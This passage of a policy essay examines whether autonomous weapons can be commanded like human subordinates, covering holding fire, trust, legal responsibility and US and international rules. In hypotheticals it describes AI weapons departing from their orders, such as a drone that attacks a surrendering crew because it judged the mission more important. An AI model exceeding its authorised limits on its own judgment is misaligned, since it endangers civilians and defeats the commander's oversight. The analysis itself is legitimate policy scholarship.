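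Hepworth and colleagues write that a complex environment makes a machine more likely to misinterpret its orders and act beyond acceptable bounds, yet they also require machines to operate predictably within their situation. They suggest that a machine could divide its mission into parts and delegate these to other machines. If the first machine misread the commander's intent, it would pass on the mistake in its orders, and the others might carry out those orders exactly as given.

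Shattuck found that human subordinates are hard to predict too, and armies accept this because rigid obedience has often done them more harm. But a battalion has several captains, who are unlikely to misread an order in the same way at once. If an army installed one language model in a thousand drones, they might all make the same mistake together. The army could test that model far more often than it could test a captain, although Payne's results suggest that the tests would have to vary conditions that testers may overlook, such as deadlines.

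A machine that departs from its orders goes beyond what the commander authorised, whether its reason is good or bad. The commander needs a way to permit departures for good reasons without permitting those for bad ones.

### Holding fire when in doubt

One possible solution is to let the machine reinterpret its order only to rule out targets, never to add them. An army might have a language model review each target and remove any that no longer served the order's purpose, while separate and much simpler software prevented it from adding new ones. The commander would then know the limits of what the drone could attack, though not whether it would attack everything within them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military Decision-Making Process* makes a related call for abort criteria and a clear division between human and machine authority.

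This would remove the danger to the farmhouse. It would also give the drone all the permission it needs in the three cases, since it should refrain from attacking in each. Human practice offers a precedent. Losing contact doesn't expand a soldier's authority to kill, and soldiers can usually hold fire even when the rules would let them shoot.

A rule that applies "when in doubt" still needs a threshold for doubt. Let *p* be the probability that circumstances have changed enough to make an attack wrong, *H* the harm of a wrong attack, and *V* the value of a right one. Attacking is better on average only if (1 − *p*)*V* > *pH*, or equivalently *p* < *V* / (*V* + *H*). If a commander considers a wrong attack nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, the drone should attack only when *p* is below 10 per cent. Someone has to choose *H* and *V* before the mission, and these values can't override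 the law, which doesn't allow a commander to weigh the lives of people known to have surrendered against a military gain.

The consequences of holding fire vary enormously with the task. If the drone spares a vehicle on the far bank, the company may have to deal with it in the morning. If a ship's defensive gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die, and The Blaze cites the loss of ships and sailors as the consequence of restraint where missiles outpace human reactions. If the commander considers letting a missile through nine times as bad as a wrong shot, the gun should fire unless *p* is above 90 per cent. For such a weapon, a fixed profile with a sailor ready to switch it off is probably better than software that pauses to reassess.

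When the link works, the machine can also refer the decision to a person, as Annett and Giordano want for every engagement. They accept the delay because they think it allows more accurate decisions, but that requires the person to have time to think. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues that in Ukraine, human approval can become nominal once there are more targets than any operator can review. An operator who receives two hundred doubtful cases an hour has eighteen seconds for each, and may start approving them all.

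Holding fire also helps only if the machine detects a reason for doubt. After midnight, a drone that has not been told of the ceasefire finds the same vehicles in the same field, and its estimate of *p* may not change. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, models often missed uncertainty even when a document pointed it out. In the part of the brief on known facts, they made the mistakes the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, in 44 per cent of the cases where they could have.

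The most reliable safeguard for a ceasefire is therefore a time limit. The drone's authority to attack could expire after, say, an hour without contact, whatever its software concluded about the situation. This requires no interpretation of intent, but the enemy could disarm the drone by jamming it for an hour. A longer limit would make jamming less useful but leave more time for an attack after the fighting had officially ended. The commander would have to weigh these risks before launch, when he might know whether talks were under way.

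An enemy can exploit other forms of restraint. Once it learned that the drones held fire when people stood near a vehicle with their hands raised, it could post soldiers there to fake surrender. The law forbids this, but engineers would still have to decide how readily the drone should treat raised hands as surrender. If it rejected the signal too often, it would kill people who were really surrendering.

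Software may also stop for reasons unrelated to the mission. In the planning tests, the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief in one of the ten scenarios and four out of five in another, mid-sentence and without explanation. A military version would presumably have different filters, but the commander would need to know about them, because a drone that stops unexpectedly can endanger the soldiers relying on it.

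If the drone has correctly spared the vehicle on the bridge, that vehicle may still have a working gun, and the jamming will have prevented any report. The leading platoon could drive onto the bridge at first light, believing the way is clear. A commander who allows the drone to hold fire has to plan for the targets it leaves, perhaps by sending scouts ahead and keeping an anti-tank team ready, much as he would if he weren't sure a lieutenant had reached the ford.

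## Trust and responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

If a lieutenant promises to cover a ford and doesn't go, her commander can ask her why, and if she has no good reason, he can reprimand or remove her. If a drone fails to reach the far bank because its battery ran out, he may be furious, but he can reproach only the people who charged, built or chose it.

People say "trust" in both cases but mean different things. Reliance is confidence in tested performance. A climber relies on a rope because ropes of that kind have held before. Personal trust is confidence in someone who has accepted an obligation and can be blamed for failing to meet it. In the 1980s, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by what happens when they go wrong. Kant's neighbours supposedly told the time by his daily walk. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, they would have been late, but he wouldn't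 have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to walk for their benefit.

A commander needs to be able to rely on a lieutenant to read a map and to trust her to tell him the truth if she gets lost.

### Whether one-way confidence is enough

Both Bunker and Hepworth's group deny that a commander and a machine can trust each other. But Hepworth's group thinks one-way trust, from the commander to the machine, "can possibly be sufficient" for their driverless ambulance, provided the vehicle is reliable and people oversee it.

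A machine's trust in its commander probably matters little. A lieutenant needs to trust her commander because taking initiative is risky for her. If she expects him to support her after an honest mistake, she is more likely to act on her own judgment and to report her mistakes. An autonomous ambulance has no career to protect, so it can take a detour without first being sure of its commander's support.

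The more serious loss is in the commander's confidence in the machine. The functional trust that Hepworth and colleagues describe is reliance. The company commander left much out of his order because he expected the lieutenant to honour unstated obligations, such as not burning down the village beside the ford. He can rely on a machine to spare the village only if someone has specified that behaviour or tested for it.

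The condition about oversight is also hard to meet. At the fallen tree, the ambulance used the most discretion just when its commander couldn't supervise it. It meets the condition only if oversight means certifying the vehicle beforehand and reviewing its records afterwards, rather than supervising it live. Trust then depends almost entirely on the vehicle's reliability. That may be acceptable for an ambulance that gets more casualties to surgery than the alternatives do. But an armed machine also endangers people on the other side, and civilians, who never agreed to rely on it.

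Devitt tries to bring obligation back in by treating trust between people and military AI as an explicit contract. She writes that trusting the machine means believing it will keep the contract, which implies an obligation on both the AI and its developer. The developer's obligation makes sense, because a company can promise that its software recognises raised hands at night from 300 metres, and a court can hold it to that promise. But a machine cannot accept an obligation or answer for breaking one, so saying that it has one adds nothing to saying that people rely on it. A commander who launches the drone is therefore placing his personal trust in the engineers, testers and officers who vouched for it, most of whom he has never met.

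### How a lieutenant and a machine earn confidence

Armies have worked hard to give commanders good reason to trust their subordinates personally. Michael describes how Prussian and German officers trained for three years, sat difficult standardised examinations and served briefly as non-commissioned officers. The sergeants took leadership classes and discussed field exercises with the officers. A captain who sent a lieutenant off alone therefore knew a good deal about how the army had trained him, even if the two had just met.

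A commander can also use a lieutenant's record to judge how she would act in situations she hasn't faced. If she once admitted losing a valuable radio when she could have blamed a private, he has some reason to think she would report shooting the wrong man, even though the two events have little in common except her honesty. Character isn't a perfect guide, as Calley showed at My Lai after going through officer training.

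A machine's record consists of test results, which can cover far more cases than an army could watch any lieutenant handle. Suppose testers show the drone *n* surrendering crews and it never attacks one. If its true rate of wrongful attack were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

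The calculation depends on the crews the drone meets in war resembling those in the trials. If the testers filmed every surrender in daylight, the commander can learn very little from the 3,000 trials about a surrender at four in the morning in the rain. He can't rely on the drone's character to fill that gap, as he might rely on the lieutenant's. He also doesn't always know which differences matter. In Payne's wargames, adding a deadline was enough to reverse how well two language models did.

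Software updates cause another difficulty, because a new version may make the drone behave differently in ways nobody intended. Testers would have to repeat at least some of their work after each update, whereas a lieutenant who comes back from a course is still the person her commander knew. On the other hand, a thousand drones with the same software share one track record. A commander who loses a drone in the middle of a battle knows just as much about its replacement, which would not be true if he lost a lieutenant.

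### What cadets and officers think of serving with machines

Paul Lushenko, an instructor at the US Army War College, and the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets to test the common assumption that young people training as officers will readily trust AI in a future war (*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, 2024). They asked about "centaur" teams, in which people direct the machines, and "minotaur" teams, in which the machines direct the people. Hepworth and colleagues report that the cadets were more willing to deploy in centaur teams.

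Commanding machines through intent is a centaur arrangement, so this is mildly encouraging for those who propose it. But a cadet who prefers human direction may still not want to serve beside an armed machine that has lost contact with the human directing it. The preference may also change. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast about the research with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that cadets can be trained to trust minotaur teams about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions.

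Higher-ranking officers have doubts too. In October 2023 Lushenko ran an experiment at the war colleges in Carlisle and Newport, which he describes in the Modern War Institute podcast *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read about an imaginary war in which American forces used a new AI-enhanced technology, then rated their trust in partnering with it. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose and the oversight it received. He had nearly 100 responses from officers who happened to be available, so the results may not hold for the whole officer corps. In a 2024 Brookings Institution commentary, also titled *Trust but verify*, he reports that the officers generally questioned the merits of such partnerships. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. He also says in the podcast that senior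 officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust because the military's leaders keep describing them as game-changing.

Experience may change such opinions. Michael cites Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's survey of American soldiers and airmen who direct air strikes from the ground. Respondents considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those who had worked more with drones were more likely to prefer them. Human pilots flew these drones remotely, so respondents were judging a crew as well as a machine.

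All these surveys measure what people think, and soldiers can be confident in a machine that isn't trustworthy. Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, makes this distinction in the podcast. He worries about trust as an "unquestioning attitude" and wants armies to teach people when to question an AI, much as they teach soldiers when to question an order. Sparrow adds that growing up with a technology may help people understand it better or may stop them noticing its flaws. A cadet's ease with computers is therefore weak evidence that the computers work well.

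### Who answers for a subordinate's crime

Personal trust goes with the possibility of blame, which armies have written into law. If one of the sergeant's soldiers at the roadblock shoots a man who has surrendered, the soldier answers for the killing. An order to shoot is no defence, because he had a duty to refuse it. The sergeant answers for giving such an order. Officers further up may also answer for how they supervised the people they gave authority to. A court can convict all of them, and the soldier's guilt doesn't reduce his commander's.

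Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that can hold officers responsible for crimes they neither carried out nor ordered. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a subordinate's breach does not excuse his superiors if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that he was committing it or was going to, and they failed to take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule for military commanders, which applies even to a commander who did not know of the crime but, in the circumstances, "should have known". The crime must also have resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

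The rule makes sense for a company commander whose soldiers murder prisoners. It fits the drone over the far bank badly, if the drone kills crews who are trying to surrender:

| What Article 28 requires | Soldiers who murder prisoners | A drone that kills surrendering crews |
|---|---|---|
| Forces under the commander's effective control | He can give them orders and expect obedience. | He launched it, but jamming has cut the link. |
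| A crime committed by those forces | The soldiers have committed murder. | The drone can't commit a crime. |
| He knew or should have known | He had heard that they were beating prisoners. | A test report said that it often missed raised hands at night. |
| He failed to prevent the crime, punish it or report it | He could have removed the soldiers or sent them for trial. | He could have kept it on the ground, but has nobody to punish. |

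The main obstacle to holding a commander liable is the requirement that the subordinate committed a crime. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings and normally requires that they acted with intent and knowledge. If a drone hasn't committed a crime, its commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one.

The first row matters too, because judges consider what a commander could realistically have done. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops remotely in a foreign country. A commander whose drone is out of contact could make a similar argument about the hours after launch, so a prosecutor would have to concentrate on what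 the commander did before launch.

A court could still convict the commander of a crime of his own. If he launched the drone to kill the surrendering crews, or knew that it would kill them in the ordinary course of events, he used it much as he might use a rifle. But suppose he didn't know and should have, because the test report was on his desk and he didn't read it. If soldiers had done the killing, that might be enough to convict him under Article 28. Because a drone did it, the prosecutor would have to prove intent or knowledge, and would probably fail. The commander is therefore less likely to be convicted for neglecting his machines than for neglecting his soldiers, which is the wrong way round if machines are harder to trust.

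National law may cover some of a commander's responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions through lesser offences such as dereliction of duty. Governments could also create an offence of negligently using such a weapon. This offence would rest on the commander's own carelessness, so courts would not have to treat the machine as guilty.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow thinks the problem goes deeper than the wording of treaties. In *Killer Robots*, an article from 2007, he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, he would be a war criminal. Sparrow asked who should take the blame when the aircraft chose the target itself, and argued roughly as follows:

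1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly be blamed if they disclosed the system's limits and the machine makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't fairly be blamed for choices that the machine made and he didn't.
4. The machine can't be held responsible, because punishing it would be meaningless when it can't suffer.
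5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is unjust to use such a weapon.

This has become known as the responsibility gap, a phrase the philosopher Andreas Matthias had used in 2004 for machines that learn. Sparrow compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that no adult fully controls them but who can't be fully responsible for what they do.

He defends the first premise mostly by appealing to respect. If armies kill people and nobody has to answer for it, he argues, they treat the dead as vermin. He still holds something like this view. In the podcast he says that computers won't be wracked by regret or put on trial for war crimes, and can't explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag.

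Critics usually attack the third premise. Commanders already answer for stray shells because they fire knowing that some will stray, and critics argue that a commander could accept responsibility for a drone in the same way when he launches it. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He thought it worked for a weapon that sometimes malfunctions, but that holding the commander responsible became less fair as the machine took over more of the choice of target. Ordinary life offers some support for both sides, because people can agree in advance to pay for harm they can't control, but it is much harder for them to agree to be guilty of it. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay when it bites a stranger, even if he took every precaution, but few people would send him to prison for it.

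This is a problem for the argument from precedent. It is fair to blame a commander for what a drone with a fixed target profile attacks, but a drone that could reinterpret his intent would sometimes do things he couldn't foresee. The more a machine's judgment resembles a subordinate's, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its particular choices, and unlike the lieutenant, the machine can't take the blame itself.

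### A chain of decisions with nobody to blame

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap because a hierarchy of people decides to design, buy, test and launch autonomous weapons. They conclude that "a chain of responsibility is always present", and that claiming human decisions are absent only obscures it. They would also hold military units accountable as a whole through the team's controls and norms, whereas meaningful human control focuses on the individual operator.

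Investigators could nearly always find the people whose decisions made a weapon's use possible, but making one of those decisions doesn't by itself put someone at fault. Suppose an engineer trains a drone's software mostly on daylight film, because that is what she was given, and says so in her notes. A tester measures how well the software recognises surrender at dusk, finds that it meets the required standard and records the result. A procurement officer approves the drone for use "in low light". The company commander reads this and launches it at three in the morning, which he takes the approval to cover. Together they kill four people who have their hands up, though each of them did a competent job by the rules they had.

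Holding a whole unit accountable helps only partly. An army can retrain the unit, change its procedures or withdraw its drones, and a government can compensate the victims' families. None of these measures punishes anyone for a crime, and if everyone in the unit shares the blame, each person's share may be too small for anyone to feel responsible.

The rejoinder needs care, however, because people also die in wars without anyone being culpable. When Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location in Khowst, all his sources agreed. He made a terrible mistake, but nobody has suggested that it was a crime. If the drone's software fails to recognise a surrender, it is comparable to a soldier who didn't see the raised hands, and he might well be innocent too. The kind of gap Sparrow described appears when a machine does something that would have made a human guilty. The clearest example is a drone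 whose software registers the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that the battalion's crossing matters more. The simple target-matching weapons in use today don't do this, but a machine that reasoned about its commander's purpose might.

Armies can also narrow the gap by assigning specific duties. If regulations required the tester to state the lighting conditions on the certificate and the commander to read them, the tester could be held responsible for omitting them and the commander for ignoring them. Much of what looks like a philosophical gap may be poor administration. Some deaths would still occur even when everyone had done their duty, and a government that used such weapons should at least be ready to pay compensation for those deaths without waiting to find a culprit.

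### What a commander would have to know

According to Devitt, a commander is morally responsible only if he decided freely and without coercion, had the knowledge and ability to make the decision, and could foresee its consequences reasonably well. To be legally responsible, he must also direct what the machine does and be accountable for its behaviour. Commanders could be tempted to learn as little as possible, since they are not to blame for results they couldn't have foreseen. This is a good reason for any law on the subject to include what a commander should have known.

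Before launching the drone, the company commander would need to know more than its average success rate. He would need to know what conditions the testers covered, how tonight's differ, and how the drone fails, since mistaking an ambulance for a tank is much worse than missing a tank. He should also know what it does when the link goes dead, how long it can stay in the air, whether anyone has changed its software since the tests, and which of his limits it treats as absolute. Engineers cannot tell him who is on the far bank, but he would need to know that too.

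Some of this can come from documents, but Devitt wants commanders to gain real knowledge by working extensively with a system in simulations, exercises, trials and operations. On the podcast, Sparrow points out that airlines have handled automation well partly because they train pilots to consider that their instruments might be wrong and to keep up the skills they need to check. Soldiers need similar practice because those who always work with an AI may lose those skills. Lushenko describes a War College exercise in which one group of students planned without AI, another used it to look for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start to write a policy. When the groups compared notes, he says, they saw how much experience and expertise a person needs to catch the AI's bad answers. Similarly, a commander who has never picked out targets at night will struggle to tell when the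 drone has picked a bad one.

A company commander can't investigate all this on the evening before an attack. He will depend on a one-page summary and on the honesty and thoroughness of whoever wrote it. If the summary doesn't cover the conditions he faces, he can keep the drone on the ground, send it somewhere emptier or give it less time. If his superior knows about the gap and orders him to launch it anyway, the superior should answer for what follows. The company commander should get the order in writing.

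## Whether current rules treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate or as a munition

Before launching the drone, the company commander reads a summary of how it was tested, how it can fail and how long it can fly. Armies write similar summaries for missiles, while their assessments of lieutenants cover judgment and character. A drone sent out with a target type, an area and a time limit may therefore have more in common with a missile than with a trusted lieutenant. If so, the relevant precedent is how armies regulate munitions.

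### The munition comparison

In the subtitle of his interview with Michael Horowitz, Schneider asks whether a human driver is to a driverless taxi as an artillery shell is to a "warbot". Horowitz's examples mostly support the analogy. One is a radar-seeking missile, which can't detect whether the radar it is flying at stands on the roof of a hospital. Air forces have used such missiles since the 1980s, and people don't usually describe the pilot as delegating a decision to the missile. The pilot decides that there is an enemy radar ahead and that attacking it is lawful. If the radar turns out to be on a hospital, investigators will ask what the pilot knew and checked.

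On this view, the drone's order to attack armoured vehicles on the far bank until dawn is a setting, like the delay on a fuse. The order also resembles detailed command, because it prescribes the task and leaves out the reason, though a detailed order goes to a person who can question it. Anyone who accepts the munition comparison can do without the second premise of the argument from precedent, since a missile has no relation to its commander's intent. Responsibility is also simpler, because it stays with whoever fired the weapon.

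The choice of comparison also affects how good the drone looks. Horowitz thinks an autonomous weapon is ready for use when it is at least as good as existing weapons, and he points out that guided weapons replaced the area bombing of the Second World War. A drone with a camera seems selective beside a shell, which can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, but crude beside a lieutenant, who might notice that the tractor is pulling a trailer full of wounded people. The fair comparison is with whatever the army would otherwise have used, which is the shell if the battalion would have shelled the far bank and the lieutenant if it would have sent a patrol.

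Ordinary munitions don't set a high standard. During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* attributes the strike to an American cruise missile and puts the dead at 155 children and staff. Such a missile can't recognise a school, so people have to identify it before launch. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could help them, such as by checking a planned target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

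### Where the comparison strains

Horowitz also describes a newer weapon, a circling drone trained on pictures of one kind of tank. It flies to an area, switches on its seeker and checks images until it finds a match, then destroys the target. Unlike the pilot with the radar-seeking missile, who had a particular radar in mind, the person who launches this drone has chosen only a kind of vehicle and, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

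A long search also gives the weapon many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose its software misidentifies one civilian vehicle in a thousand as a tank. If a missile's seeker sees two civilian vehicles during its few seconds of searching, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is about 0.2 per cent. If the drone examines 500 in a night, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is unrealistic because the same odd trailer might fool the software every time. But it shows why an error rate that an army accepts in a missile could be unacceptable in a weapon that searches for hours.

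Even so, a drone that waits for its victim is more like a mine than a lieutenant. Governments decided long ago that mines needed special rules, because the soldier who lays one can't know who will come along. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. The drone has better sensors than a mine and can move, but a time limit suits it too, because whoever launches it also can't know who will come along.

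Choosing among targets does give the drone something of a subordinate's role. If it has one warhead and finds both a tank and an armoured command vehicle, it can attack only one. The lieutenant would judge which mattered more to the crossing. The drone could follow a ranking written before launch, so it still wouldn't need her kind of judgment, but its commander would be further from the choice than the pilot was from his.

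### Directive 3000.09

The American directive draws the line in almost the same place. Its glossary counts fire-and-forget munitions as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. Horowitz's missile is therefore semi-autonomous when a pilot fires it at a radar he has selected, while the drone looking for any armoured vehicle on the far bank is an autonomous weapon.

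The directive's central requirement is that the design of both kinds of weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The U.S. Department of Defense doesn't define "appropriate", and the phrase doesn't require a person to approve each attack. For the drone, the commander would exercise most of that judgment before launch, when choosing the area, the hours and the type of target.

Testing, training and procedures must then give sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish each engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. With the link jammed, it can only stop. American doctrine tells a lieutenant in a similar position to depart from her orders and serve the intent, so the two sets of rules differ most in the situation that advocates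 of commanding machines through intent care about most:

| | Lieutenant under US Army doctrine | Autonomous weapon under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Events go beyond the limits of the order, and the radio is dead | She acts within the commander's intent and reports later. | It ends the engagement. |
| A substantially different mission or setting | Her commander judges whether she is ready. | Senior officials review the weapon again, unless it falls under an exemption. |
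| Commander's intent | She uses it to decide what to do. | People use it to judge whether an attack was a mistake. |
| Duties under the law of war | She has her own. | They fall on the people who authorise, direct or operate it. |

The directive's glossary defines an "unintended engagement" partly as collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive thus uses the commander's intent to judge the weapon's results, as one might judge a bomb that lands in the wrong street. It doesn't forbid software that reasons about a commander's purpose, but such software would still have to keep the weapon within its limits.

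The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as the driverless ambulance that took an unapproved detour. If the ambulance carried a mortar, the directive would bar it from extending an attack beyond its set limits just because no one answered the radio.

The stopping rule, though, works only for limits that the weapon can measure, such as a geographic boundary or a time limit. It wouldn't stop a drone that hadn't received notice of a ceasefire, because the drone would still be within its permitted area and hours.

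The approval process for an autonomous weapon resembles the licensing of a new aircraft more than the promotion of an officer. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before entering service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. It must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, whereas a lieutenant can be moved from a desert to a city without an under secretary's approval.

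Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised guns that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need. Horowitz cautions against reading too much into the directive, which covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance on the use of force, tied to the law of armed conflict, governs how far people take part in a particular attack.

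An October 2026 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence of how well projects follow such rules. It asked officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects about six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because the tenets are guidance, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. But the directive also depends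 on monitoring after a weapon enters service, so it is a poor sign that three officials didn't know whether this would happen on their projects.

### The 2026 update

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", a phrase that could also describe a junior officer's duty. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a machine is not a link in it. It also bars companies from keeping the power to disable or alter AI that the armed forces depend on, which suggests that the phrase concerns suppliers at least as much as software.

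A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could weaken existing safeguards, including limits on where weapons may operate, the ability to terminate their use, and protection against enemy manipulation. He worried especially that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. An officer can be tricked too, but a method that reliably fools one copy of a program will probably work on every other copy.

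In mid-August, the January 2023 edition was still on *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives. By the start of December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a replacement. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, so the 2023 text is best treated as the latest known edition.

### Targeting doctrine and the person in the loop

In April 2026, two months before that order, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

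"Initiates" usually describes what a subordinate does, not what a missile does. But the chapter is a forecast, and Bloomberg's account doesn't make clear what AI would be allowed to initiate. It could propose targets for a person to approve, or it could fire unless a person objects in time, which is much closer to delegating lethal judgment. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

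Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This describes the present, so it doesn't contradict a forecast. But it is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, a ship's gun that, as Horowitz explains, can select and shoot down incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator switches it to that mode. The statement may be true if "AI" excludes such older, rule-based software. "In the loop" can also be read broadly, since a person who launches a drone in the evening has, in a sense, taken part in every attack it makes overnight.

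A person in the loop may also control very little. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If so, the machine could be doing a subordinate's work while officially described as a tool.

### The weapons convention and British policy

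Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers, mostly through a group of governmental experts. The group's draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American preference for "judgment" with campaigners' demand for control and lets the amount of each depend on the circumstances. The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A commander can set all of these limits before launch, as with a munition.

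The experts later reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding. Campaigners wanted the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported the campaign's own count of 98 governments in favour of binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opposing states can block such rules despite that support.

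The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the previous month in which 163 states had called for negotiating an instrument.

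The Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others. A ban on unpredictable weapons would most affect the machines that most resemble a good lieutenant. A drone that attacks any armoured vehicle within a marked area until dawn might be allowed. One that worked out for itself what its commander would now want, as some versions of meaningful human command require, would be much less likely to be allowed, because its commander couldn't say beforehand what it would do. Armies value this initiative in people, within limits, but under the Red Cross's proposal it would be a reason to ban a weapon.

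British policy also leans towards treating autonomous weapons as munitions. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean live supervision or simply setting the system's operating limits in advance. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include a requirement that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance has since made mission command its overarching philosophy for human commanders, with no equivalent requirement for human subordinates who act unexpectedly.

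### Governing weapons by control status

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the armed forces don't need a new framework. In the Blaze Media column that contrasted the Taiwan Strait with Tehran, he proposes writing three rules into military doctrine. Autonomous weapons would operate under the hold, tight and free settings that air defence crews already use. The responsible commander would choose the setting. The harder it was to tell lawful targets from civilians, the more restrictive the setting would have to be, and only simple surroundings would allow the most permissive ones.

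The proposal has merits. Officers already know the vocabulary, and a status is, as Thibeau puts it, "a decision with a name and an owner". If a drone under weapons free sank a ferry, investigators would at least know whom to question first. The proposal would also give the directive's vague word "appropriate" a more definite meaning that a captain could apply during operations.

Thibeau's approach fits the open sea best, where warships are large and civilians few. Even there it assumes a good deal, because the Taiwan Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and merchant ships and fishing boats would not all be gone in the first hours of a war. The statuses come from air defence, where mistakes happen even though the sky is about as uncluttered as a battlefield gets. In March 2003 a trained American Patriot missile crew, working with a familiar set of rules, shot down a British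 Tornado returning from a mission near the border of Kuwait and Iraq, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

In a city such as Tehran, Thibeau would set weapons hold and have a person authorise every engagement. This is sensible, but the weapon would no longer be operating autonomously, and a jammed drone would be useless because it could not receive authorisation. Weapons hold still permits self-defence, so someone would also have to decide whether a vehicle with no one aboard may kill to protect itself. For attacks on people, the answer should surely be no.

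Software would also need a numerical threshold for the positive identification that weapons tight requires, which the rules describe to a crew only in words. A programmer has to choose that threshold, such as 95 or 99.9 per cent, and the choice could matter more than the commander's setting. Thibeau wants lethal decisions to have an owner, but the owner of this one might be an engineer the commander doesn't know.

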